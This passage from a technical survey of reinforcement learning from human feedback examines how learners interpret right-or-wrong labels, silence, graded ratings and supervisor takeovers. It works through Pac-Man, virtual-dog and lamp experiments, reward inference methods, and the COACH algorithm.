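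Many people also dropped out. In the comparison with numeric learners, 71 of the 126 users completed at least one session and 51 completed two or more. In the I-SABL comparison, 26 of the 43 users completed at least one and 18 completed two or more. The results include only completed sessions, so they probably overstate how often each algorithm would succeed among everyone who tried it. If people were more likely to quit when the learner was doing badly, dropout would have hidden more failures of the weaker algorithms, and the true gaps between algorithms would be larger than reported. The error rates and the shares of each strategy also cover only the people who stayed.

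### Twenty-six teachers and Pac-Man

In Loftin and colleagues' volunteer studies, silence was usually a sign of disapproval. The Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Their 26 volunteers, from a university campus, watched five-minute videos rather than training a live learner. The experimenters had played the games in the videos, and Pac-Man paused after each move so that the volunteers could press one key for a correct action or another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the data could not come from what the volunteers had seen. On average, they stayed silent on 30% of moves.

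Each participant first played the game for five minutes and practised on one video. The researchers used this practice to divide the participants into two groups of 13, matched for playing skill and for how much feedback and praise they had given. Everyone then labelled two videos, one for each of two boards, without guidance about silence. The researchers then told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had not made a mistake, and the other that it would take silence to mean that it could have done better. Both groups labelled the same two videos again, mirrored so that participants would not recognise them.

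The researchers gave each set of labels to a learner that combined Q-learning with the Advise formula and fixed C at 0.7. They averaged its score over 1,000 games, testing it each time on the moves it currently rated highest. All the learners would eventually master these boards, so a higher average means faster learning.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
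| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

With people who had no guidance about silence, the improvement was twice as large as with the simulated teacher on the first board and more than three times as large on the second. The published margins of error for these people's scores are about one point and four points, but the calculation assumes that 30 learning runs on one person's labels are independent. Since there were only 26 people, the margins could be as large as 6 and 22 points. The people's advantages over the simulated teacher, 18 and 41 points, would still be larger than that.

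Telling people that silence meant good removed most or all of that advantage, while telling them that it meant bad made almost no difference. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to show approval by staying silent, and that instructions about silence only interfere. But the instructions also changed when people should speak. The group told that silence meant good was told to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, while the other group was told to press it whenever Pac-Man was doing reasonably well. The first instruction shifts much of the approval from labels to silence, so a learner that ignores silence would lose that information, whatever people naturally mean by it.

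### Why people taught better than the simulated teacher

The simulated teacher gave sound labels when only one move could save Pac-Man from the ghost, and it stayed silent on any move that hadn't come up while it was learning. But it approved of only one winning policy, and Cederborg and colleagues think human teachers did better because they approved of several.

Sahni and colleagues, who include Cederborg, later pointed out that the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. People might instead have steered the learner towards a strategy that was easier to learn. To distinguish between the two explanations, they built small grid worlds with more than one best route and simulated teachers with different preferences. In one world, two equally short routes led to the goal, but pits lined one of them, so a learner still exploring would often fall in.

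Learners did best when the teacher favoured the safe route, and even those guided along the risky route learned faster than those whose teacher approved of both. A teacher that insists on one route leaves the learner less to explore. Over 1,000 runs, the average reward with the risky-route teacher was significantly below the best possible score until the 109th game, compared with the 177th for the teacher that approved of both routes.

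This is evidence against the idea that approving many strategies generally makes teaching better. The idea could still hold for Pac-Man, where the simulated teacher punished good moves throughout the board, whereas the two routes in the grid world parted at a single square. People do seem to consider how risky a strategy is to learn. In a related experiment, *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) found that 60% of participants preferred to discourage the risky part of a grid, while 40% had no preference. Favouring safe strategies could therefore explain some of the human advantage in Pac-Man. The comparison also used only one simulated policy for each board, and a different winning policy might have made a better teacher.

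### Whether silence meant approval

Cederborg and colleagues also reused the labels from people who had been given no guidance and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as a "right" label improved learning on both boards. Even when people had been told that silence meant bad, treating it as approval worked better than treating it as bad.

However, the improvement might have nothing to do with what the teachers meant. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by labelling every move in the videos "right", without human judgement, and in a separate run labelling every move "wrong". The learner did significantly better when every move was labelled "right". The experimenters had played the games in the videos and won some of them, whereas random play almost always ends in death. A move that appears in the videos is therefore likely to be better than one that doesn't,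 and a learner that favours such moves is partly imitating the experimenters.

The Advise formula shows how the two explanations can give the same result. With C at 0.7, treating silence as "right" raises the probability that a move is good from 0.5 to 0.7, while moves that never appeared in the videos stay at 0.5. If silence instead carries no information but 70% of the moves in the videos were good, a learner that knew this would start those moves at 0.7 and leave them there. Counting silence as approval could therefore be correcting a prior that was too low for these moves.

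The quality of the videos would also explain why the learner did better when it disregarded what some teachers had been told about silence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that video quality contributed to the result, and say they would need to test other tasks before concluding that people mean silence as approval. A more direct check would be to count how often people were silent after good and bad moves, as Loftin and colleagues did with the dog. The boards are small enough to work out which moves were good.

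In Pac-Man, teachers may also have stayed silent because they couldn't tell whether a move was right. Everyone could tell whether the dog had run towards the rat, but some Pac-Man moves are hard to judge, and the practice video was partly meant to give people experience commenting on them. A teacher who is silent for this reason is neither approving nor disapproving.

Loftin and colleagues provide the better evidence about what people mean by silence, because they compared silence directly with whether the move was correct. But they used one very simple task, and the proportion of reward-focused teachers varied from 55% among volunteers to 11% among paid workers. A designer therefore can't safely assume that silence has a fixed meaning, and has to estimate its meaning for each teacher or ignore silence.

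### Silence from someone who can take over

Silence has a clearer meaning when a person supervises a robot and can take the controls at any time. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that by not stepping in, the supervisor shows that the robot's behaviour is good enough. In their model, the supervisor compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do:

probability of taking over = Φ( value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c )

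Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, and c is the effort of stepping in. If the supervisor's own action is better than the robot's by 1, they take over 84% of the time when c is 0, but only 16% of the time when c is 2. So when stepping in is easy, silence is strong evidence that the robot was doing well, but when it takes a lot of effort, silence shows only that the robot wasn't doing badly enough to justify it.

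Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on a simulated spacecraft landing and three simulated robot-arm tasks. After 15 attempts at each task, it matched or beat five other methods of learning from interventions. The simulated supervisors followed the formula the learner assumed, just as the simulated teachers for Advise and SABL had followed the formulas those methods assumed.

Even a supervisor who always steps in to prevent mistakes may leave the goal unclear. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a spacecraft can avoid interventions by landing successfully or by staying away from the ground. Silence would then rule out crashing without showing the learner that it should land.

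Real supervisors are also less reliable than the simulated ones. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised three simulated tasks and tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's action in only 52% to 70% of cases. They may have been right that the robot needed help, but the action they chose was often no improvement.

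## Labels that depend on how good the action is

In the last-pellet state, a teacher is much more likely to mistake the detour to the left for a good move than to mistake a walk into the ghost for one. Advise and SABL don't allow for this, because they use the same error rate for every wrong move.

Labeling mistakes should be more common when actions are close in value, because the teacher may not notice the difference, or luck may hide it. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) gives the example of Texas hold'em poker, where a poor decision can bring a huge reward and a teacher may then praise it.

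*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives a similar pattern from a more general assumption, which is only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain margin of the best reward available. The Boltzmann formula gives the distribution that meets this condition with the fewest further assumptions. A more careless person has a wider margin, and so a higher temperature.

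### Praise that fades with distance

He and colleagues consider actions that lie on a scale, such as the brightness settings of a lamp. The teacher prefers one action in each state, and d is the distance between that action and the one the learner took. The chance of praise falls off with distance along a Gaussian, or bell curve:

probability of "right" = m+ × e^(−d²/(2σ²))

probability of "wrong" = m− × [ 1 − (1 − ε) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)) ]

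Here m+ is the chance of a "right" for the preferred action, and m− is the chance of a "wrong" for an action very far from it. The width of the curve, σ, is the teacher's tolerance. In this model, the small constant ε leaves some chance of a "wrong" for the preferred action. The teacher stays silent with the remaining probability.

The table shows the model with σ = 1, both maximum rates set to 0.9, and ε = 0.01. A "right" label for any action other than the preferred one counts as a mistake.

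| Steps from the preferred action | "Right" | "Wrong" | Share of labels that are mistaken | Average label balance after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1% | +17.8 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 60% | +3.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 14% | −13.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1% | −17.6 |

This teacher almost always labels the preferred action correctly but mislabels its neighbour more than half the time, so no single error rate describes the teacher's labels.

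If Advise evaluates each action separately with C at 0.8, a balance of 3.7 gives the neighbouring action a 0.99 probability of being right. The formula for a single intended action works better because it compares the actions with one another. After 20 trials of each, the preferred action leads its neighbour by about 14, which gives odds of about 300 million to 1 in its favour.

This ranking is less dependable early in training. After one trial of each action, the two balances are equal half the time, and the neighbour's is higher 6% of the time. The ranking also depends on the learner having tried the preferred action. If there are six actions and the learner has tried only the neighbour, 20 times with the average result, it gives the neighbour a probability of 97% and will take the preferred action only about once in 180 moves.

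A learner that knows the curve can use a label on one action as evidence about nearby actions. Suppose the six actions are positions in a row, all equally likely to be the preferred one, and the teacher labels position 3. The table gives the probability that each position is the preferred one, under the graded model and under Advise with C = 0.8.

| Position | Graded, after "right" | Graded, after "wrong" | Advise, after "right" | Advise, after "wrong" |
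|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

In the graded model, a "wrong" is much stronger evidence than a "right", because this teacher often praises near misses but hardly ever criticises the preferred action. A "wrong" divides the odds on position 3 by about 70, while a "right" multiplies them by only about 3.3.

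When the two maximum rates differ, silence can also be evidence of how far an action is from the preferred one. If the rates are equal, the teacher is silent about equally often at every distance. But for a teacher who mostly praises, with m+ at 0.9 and m− at 0.1, the chance of silence rises from 10% for the preferred action to 41% one step away and 79% two steps away.

All of this requires actions that lie on a scale. The actions in Pac-Man (up, down, left and right) have no such order, so the model would have to measure distance another way, such as by the difference in Q-values.

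### How ABLUF fits the curve

He and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback (ABLUF), has to estimate the preferred action in every state as well as m+, m− and σ. Expectation–maximisation, which I-SABL uses, would average over all possible values of the last three. But σ has no upper limit, and each extra unknown makes the average slower to compute. ABLUF therefore deals with σ separately:

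1. Hold σ fixed and estimate the preferred actions much as I-SABL does, with the two maximum rates in place of the silence rates.
2. Hold the preferred actions fixed and adjust σ. In the model, the chance of praise for an action divided by the chance of praise for the preferred action depends only on σ, because m+ cancels. ABLUF compares this ratio with the one in the record and moves σ a small step in the direction that narrows the gap. It treats "wrong" labels the same way, using the action the teacher dislikes most as the reference.
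3. Take the action that now seems to be the preferred one, record the teacher's response, and start again.

If a teacher has praised the preferred action 90% of the time and its neighbour 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.56, which fits a σ of about 0.92.

The second step uses the guesses from the first, so wrong guesses about the preferred actions also distort the estimate of σ. He et al. tested this with simulated teachers whose true σ was 1, allowing 15 steps per state. The estimates were accurate in most settings but poor with nine actions and four states, where 15 steps weren't enough to find the preferred actions. A version of the algorithm given the true σ did best, and ABLUF did better than versions with σ wrongly fixed at 0.1 or 3.

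### Two experiments with people

In the first human experiment, 40 trainers taught a virtual dog where to go to catch a rat. The rat appeared at one of the screen's four edges, then moved to one of six points along that edge. The dog chose one of the same six points. Each edge had a best point, where the rat was most likely to go, but by the researchers' formulas the rat went there only 40% to 57% of the time. A dog that went to a best point near the middle of an edge would catch the rat 71% of the time, compared with 55% at the next point along. Trainers labelled the dog's choice after seeing where both animals ended up, so one chase was poor evidence of whether the dog had chosen well.

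Each trainer taught three learners in a random order, for at most 15 steps per edge. One used ABLUF and another used I-SABL with an error rate of 0.1. The third used the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which treated the responses as rewards of +1, −1 and 0 and gave a bonus to actions it had rarely tried. ABLUF finished in fewer steps, caught more rats per step and ended up closer to the best points. All three differences were significant at the 1% level.

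The second experiment involved 40 students in a room with a remotely controlled lamp. The learners had to find which of ten brightness levels each student preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. A fourth method let the students set the lamp themselves. There was no limit on the number of steps. Before moving on, students spent a minute at the level they had settled on to check that they still liked it.

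The table gives averages for each of the three situations. Discomfort is the sum of the squared distances between the levels tried and the preferred level.

| Method | Discomfort | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Setting the lamp directly | 17.8 | 7.9 |
| I-SABL | 23.2 | 8.2 |
| UCB | 40.5 | 14.7 |

ABLUF's lead was again significant at the 1% level. Surprisingly, labelling worked better than setting the lamp directly. He and colleagues explain that when setting the lamp themselves, people have to compare similar levels to find their favourite, and they overshoot. A student who found the light too bright would often pick a very dark level next, and then need more steps to come back.

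ABLUF's lead over I-SABL and UCB is harder to interpret, because only ABLUF treated the levels as a scale. When a student said a level was wrong, ABLUF also lowered its estimate of the levels next to it, while the other two learned only about that level. Some of the advantage could come from applying each label to neighbouring levels, which a learner could do without assuming that labelling errors depend on how good the action is.

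He and colleagues partly addressed this in a test with simulated teachers. They generated the chances of each response at random, requiring only that the best action had the highest chance of praise and the lowest chance of criticism. Neighbouring actions were then no more alike than distant ones, yet ABLUF still did better than both rivals. This suggests that allowing for praise of actions other than the best also helps, although nobody has confirmed this with human teachers by giving I-SABL the same information about the scale.

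### Best or good enough

When a teacher labels the neighbouring action "right", the label is a mistake only if "right" means "the best action". If the teacher means "good enough", it may be correct. The people who taught Pac-Man seemed to accept several winning strategies, which fits the looser meaning. Someone who approves a written answer could likewise mean that it is the best possible or merely acceptable.

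A simple way to model this is to give the teacher a standard and make praise more likely the further an action's value exceeds it:

probability of "right" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(value − standard)/τ))

An action exactly at the standard is labelled "right" half the time, and τ sets how sharply the teacher's response changes around that point. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve for ratings with several grades, with a cutpoint between each grade and the next. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula by treating a punishment as a sign that the teacher preferred the behaviour they had expected. In their version, the standard is the value of that expected behaviour, which the learner may never observe.

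For the last-pellet state, with τ at 50 points, a strict teacher and a lenient one would respond as follows:

| Move | Q-value | Chance of "right", standard of 450 | Chance of "right", standard of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 509 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Left or down | about 410 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Right | −501 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

After 20 labels on the move "left", the average balance is about −7.5 with the strict teacher and +10.8 with the lenient one. The version of Advise that judges each move separately will be almost certain that "left" is wrong with the strict teacher and right with the lenient one. Both conclusions are correct about whether that teacher accepts the move. To find the best move, the learner should compare the moves' balances, and "up" has the highest balance with either teacher.

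That comparison works only because the lenient teacher is inconsistent. If the teacher always praised every move worth more than 350, then up, left and down would always be labeled "right", and the learner could not tell that up was better. With the curve above, the lenient teacher praises up more often than left, so the gap between their balances grows.

The learner can't work out the standard from the labels alone. Adding 100 points to the standard and to every action's value leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so the learner can infer only how far each action's value is from the standard.

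More grades would give the learner more information about the actions that pass. With "bad", "acceptable" and "good", the lenient teacher could separate the detour from the winning move. A choice among four grades can carry two bits of information, twice the maximum for a binary label. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) study a learner that receives a score with several levels at the end of each episode, such as a complete game, and prove that its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Their bound gets looser as the number of levels rises, partly because the highest score rises too, so it doesn't show that finer grades speed up learning.

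In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to rate the behaviour of robots on two tasks. Their method uses only the order of the ratings, so it can give different values to two stretches of behaviour with the same rating. It did better than an earlier method that pushed everything with the same rating towards the same value. Participants differed substantially in how they rated, but reported that rating took little mental effort.

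### From a policy to a reward

Advise and ABLUF infer the intended action separately in each state. Although ABLUF estimates the teacher's habits from labels in all states, a label in one state is no direct evidence about the right action in another. But a teacher's labels usually reflect the same aim in every state. If the learner could infer the intended reward, it could work out what to do in states the teacher has never labelled.

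This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from behaviour or feedback and reasons back to a reward function. For right-or-wrong labels, the simplest version has three steps:

1. For each candidate reward, compute its best policy.
2. Compare every label with that policy. A label that agrees with it has probability C, and one that disagrees has probability 1 − C. Multiply these together to get the likelihood of all the labels under that reward.
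3. Multiply each likelihood by the reward's prior, and divide by the total.

Suppose Pac-Man is in a vertical corridor of three squares, with a pellet just above the top square and a cherry just below the bottom one. Eating either ends the game, and γ is 0.9. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to each of two candidate rewards. One gives 10 points for the pellet and nothing for the cherry, so the best policy is to go up from every square. The other swaps these values, so the best policy is to go down from every square.

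A teacher with C = 0.8 now answers "right" when Pac-Man moves up from the top square. This raises the probability of the pellet reward from 0.5 to 0.8. It also raises the probability that up is intended in each of the other two squares to 0.8, although the teacher hasn't labelled any move there. With Advise, the probabilities for those two squares would stay at 0.5.

Labels from different states can also correct one another. Suppose the teacher then labels moving up from the middle square "right" but moving up from the bottom square "wrong". The table gives the probability of each label under the two rewards, and under a third that the learner hasn't considered yet.

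| Candidate reward | Top: up is "right" | Middle: up is "right" | Bottom: up is "wrong" | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet worth 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.128 |
| Cherry worth 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
| Each worth 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 |

With only the first two candidates, the pellet reward has a posterior probability of 0.128 ÷ 0.160, or 0.8. The learner therefore treats the "wrong" label at the bottom as probably a mistake, and assigns the action "up" a probability of 0.8 there, whereas Advise would assign it 0.2.

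But the teacher may have meant it. If the pellet and the cherry are each worth 10 points, Pac-Man should eat whichever is nearer, and all three labels are consistent with that policy. When the learner adds this third candidate with the same prior as the other two, the candidate's posterior is 0.76, and the probability that up is a best move from the bottom square falls to 0.19. Sharing labels between states can therefore mislead a learner whose list of candidates leaves out what the teacher wants.

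Loftin and colleagues used such a list, of 192 policies, on the 15-by-15 grid. When the teacher labelled nearly every move and SABL assumed the correct strategy, it needed about 40 labels on average, or fewer than one for every five squares. A learner that treated each square separately would need at least one label per square. But the teacher's policy was always on the list, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it isn't.

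### Letting the size of a mistake count

The three-step method treats every move that isn't the best as equally wrong. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, combine inference about rewards with the idea that labels depend on value. Under a candidate reward R,

probability of "right" for action a = e^(α × Q(s, a)) ÷ (sum of e^(α × Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

probability of "wrong" for action a = 1 − probability of "right"

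The Q-values are those of the best policy under R, and α measures how much confidence the learner has in the teacher.

With α = 1, a teacher who wants only the pellet has an 87% chance of labeling a move up from the top square "right", because moving down there only wastes two steps. At the bottom square the chance is 99.97%, because moving down there ends the game with nothing. The "wrong" at the bottom is therefore almost impossible to explain as a slip, and the third reward's posterior rises from 0.76 to above 0.999.

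The formula gives odd results when actions tie. The probabilities of a "right" add up to 1 across the available actions, so if two actions are equally good, each gets a "right" at most half the time, even from a perfect teacher. Cui and Niekum say that several actions can be best in one state, but under their formula, praise for an action is weaker evidence for a reward that ties it with other best actions than for a reward that makes it the only best action.

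There are too many possible rewards to list, so Cui and Niekum's learner samples them. It makes small random changes to a reward, recomputes the best policy, and tends to keep the changes that make the labels more probable. It then shows the teacher a stretch of behaviour it predicts will be informative, and the teacher divides that behaviour into good and bad parts, which labels many actions at once. In an illustrative run on a five-by-five grid, the learner started with two demonstrations and chose four single actions for the teacher to label. Its policy loss, which is how far its policy fell short of the best one, dropped from 60% to zero.

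Sampling is slow because every new candidate requires solving the whole task again. Baur and colleagues avoid this by training neural networks to estimate the reward and the Q-values together. On small grids, this took about 5 seconds, while sampling took about 155, and the resulting policies were comparable or better.

### What the labels leave open

Even when labels identify the intended policy, they may not identify the reward. As Cui and Niekum point out, many rewards share the same best policy, and every policy is best under a reward of zero everywhere. If a teacher only praises, the three-step method can't rule out the zero reward, since every "right" label is consistent with it.

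The corridor is a less extreme example. From the bottom square, the pellet is three moves away and worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1 points. Moving up is therefore the best choice whether the cherry is worth nothing or 8 points, and the two rewards give the same likelihood to any set of labels under the three-step method. But if someone lengthens the corridor by one square at the bottom, the pellet is worth only 7.29 points from the new bottom square. Pac-Man should then go down if the cherry is worth 8 points and up if it is worth nothing, so a learner that had inferred the old policy perfectly would still have to guess which way to go.

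Labels that depend on value can distinguish these two rewards. Under Cui and Niekum's formula with α = 1, the teacher has a 99.97% chance of labeling a move up from the original bottom square "right" if the cherry is worth nothing, but only a 52% chance if it is worth 8 points. Frequent inconsistency about which of two moves is right is therefore evidence that the moves are close in value, and a teacher who never made mistakes would not provide it.

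Even then, the labels leave some ambiguity about the reward. Doubling every reward and halving α doesn't change the probability of any label, so the learner can't separate the size of the rewards from how careful the teacher is. Adding a potential-based reward has no effect on the label probabilities either, because it shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount. The learner has to use its prior to choose among the rewards that remain. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with all rewards equally likely, but notes that a designer could use the prior to add knowledge about the task or the person.

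The learner also has to decide how to act while several rewards are still possible. It can average them, but the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Choi and Kim's finding that the best policy for the average reward can conflict with the behaviour used to infer it. Suppose that, given the labels, the learner finds the pellet reward and the cherry reward equally likely. The average gives 5 points to each, so the learner will go up from the top square and down from the bottom one, a policy that is best under neither candidate. This policy maximises expected points only if 10 points mean the same thing in both rewards, which the learner can't determine from the labels.

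Kharyal and colleagues describe exactly which rewards are consistent with a set of ratings. If there are two grades, these are the rewards that give every "good" stretch of behaviour a higher total than every "bad" one. They prove that, under their assumptions, the consistent rewards are exactly those with the lowest training error, and that no other method could narrow the set without assuming more. One assumption is that raters make no mistakes. A single wrong grade could exclude the intended reward from the set.

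Combining ratings with other kinds of feedback narrows down what the reward could be. Baur and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops as separate evidence about one reward, and multiply their likelihoods. The table compares ratings alone with all four kinds of feedback on three small grids. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. The distance measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, ignoring differences due to scale, constant shifts or added potential-based rewards.

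| Grid | Score, ratings alone | Score, all four | Distance, ratings alone | Distance, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 41 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Sparse reward | 59 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Trap | 60 | 95 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement is in the learner's behaviour. On the cliff grid it scored 100 even though its inferred reward was still far from the true one, as expected if many rewards share a best policy. The combined learner also had more feedback in total. When the researchers held the total fixed on these grids, a single informative kind of feedback often did better than a mixture of all four.

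Baur and colleagues also added noise to the ratings without including it in the learner's model. On the cliff grid, this lowered the score with ratings alone from 41 to 30, but the score with all four kinds of feedback stayed at 100. That combined score fell to 38 when the demonstrations were noisier than in the model. All of the feedback came from programs, and Baur and colleagues leave human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

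## Labels that depend on what the learner already does

In the models so far, a label depends on the learner's move and on what the teacher wants. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that teachers also compare the move with the learner's usual behaviour.

### One step by three dogs

To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

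After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and +50, with "do nothing" at zero. Its labels ranged from treats and praise to scolding and a mild electric shock. Each worker watched three walks from the same starting square. The researchers had programmed all three in advance, so the feedback did not affect what the dog did. The first two walks were bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group, and the third was always the alright one. Everyone judged the same first step of the third walk, a move to the left, but for some the dog had just improved and for others it had stayed the same or got worse.

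| Condition | First two walks | Mean response | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01 in a Kruskal–Wallis test). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which didn't differ significantly from each other.

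This result is hard to explain with any model in which a label depends only on the move and the teacher's goal, because both were the same for everyone. However, it comes from only one step in one task. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, but judging by the means, spreads and test results, there were perhaps 15 to 20 per group. Telling workers that their dog was "bad" may also have encouraged them to mark it leniently.

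### The advantage of a move

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does in that state. If π is the learner's current policy,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The earlier Q-values were for a learner that acts optimally after taking a. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one.

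Suppose the learner plays perfectly everywhere except in the last-pellet state, where it never goes down. As a beginner it mostly runs into the ghost, and V^π is −127. Later it usually goes up, and V^π is 499.

| Move | Q-value | Beginner's probability | Beginner's advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 509 | 0.1 | +636 | 0.9 | +10 |
| Left | 410 | 0.3 | +537 | 0.1 | −89 |
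| Right | −501 | 0.6 | −374 | 0 | −1,000 |

The value of left never changes, but its advantage goes from positive to negative as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to give feedback in this way. Trainers praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticise it later, respond more strongly to bigger changes, and praise a good action less once the animal has adopted it.

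The dog experiment supports only part of this proposal, because it shows that the learner's history affects feedback but not that people measure advantage. In the steady condition, the dog had taken the same first step on every walk, so the step's advantage was zero, and workers would have done nothing if they were measuring advantage. Instead they gave the step the lowest average score of the three groups. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of feedback.

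### From labels to a policy

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. It adjusts the learner's policy directly, without estimating Q-values or the teacher's intended policy. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and ρ for the total discounted reward the learner can expect from the start. A theorem due to Sutton and colleagues gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest:

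∇ρ = sum over states of d(s) × [ sum over actions of ∇π(s, a) × Q^π(s, a) ]

The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each number in θ, and d(s) is how often the learner visits state s, with later visits discounted. Three steps lead from this formula to COACH:

1. The learner can't add up every state and action, so it uses the one it has just experienced. It divides by π(s, a), because otherwise the actions it takes most often would count too much.
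2. It subtracts V^π(s) from Q^π(s, a), which turns the Q-value into an advantage. This makes no difference on average. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to zero, and anything that is the same for every action cancels.
3. Standard actor-critic algorithms have a component, the critic, that estimates the advantage from rewards. COACH puts the teacher's feedback, f, in its place.

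The result is

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Suppose the policy is a softmax with one score per move, all four moves start with equal scores, and α is 1. Labeling up "right" (f = +1) adds 0.75 to its score and subtracts 0.25 from each of the others, raising up's probability from 0.25 to 0.48. A second "right" adds only 0.52 to up's score. Silence counts as f = 0 and changes nothing, so a teacher can stop praising a good habit without weakening it.

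The second step also lets COACH tolerate teachers who praise generously. People tend to praise more than they punish, whereas the learner's advantages in any state average zero when weighted by how often it takes each action. But if a teacher adds the same amount of extra praise to every action in a state, the average update stays the same.

### What the convergence claim covers

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. A teacher would need to know the learner's exact policy to give such feedback, but in practice can only estimate it by watching the learner.

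The claim also doesn't cover a teacher who can answer only "right" or "wrong". Once the learner usually goes up, a "wrong" for going left and a "wrong" for running into the ghost count equally, although their advantages are −89 and −1,000. If every move in every state has its own score, correct labels still improve the policy on average. If states share parameters, as in a neural network, the labels for small improvements in several states could outweigh the label for a disaster in another.

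Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH also departs from the theorem by weighting all steps equally instead of giving less weight to later ones. As a result, it can settle on a worse policy when γ is below 1. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the start of the episode. They prove that E-COACH converges when the feedback is a reward, an advantage, or an error-free verdict scored 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other.

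The proof for verdicts assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy, although the general result guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point. It also assumes that a learner following the intended policy receives a 1 at every step forever. If the labels stop when the task ends, moving back and forth below the last pellet can again earn more than eating it, because E-COACH credits earlier actions with later labels.

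MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an 8-by-5 grid, using simulated feedback. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the goal and penalties for forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable when feedback could affect earlier moves |
| The same, plus a reward for each correct move | Did badly, because it avoided finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
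| Advantage | Still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | No improvement in 29% of runs | Best |

They didn't test Advise, but their simplified TAMER kept a running total of the feedback on each move. With labels of +1 and −1, that total would be the label balance multiplied by a constant. The 29% failure rate therefore suggests that any learner that chooses moves by their label balances may also fail, though the feedback in their test varied in size.

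### Training a robot and a Minecraft player

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH outside simulations by using it to train a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller to give it feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

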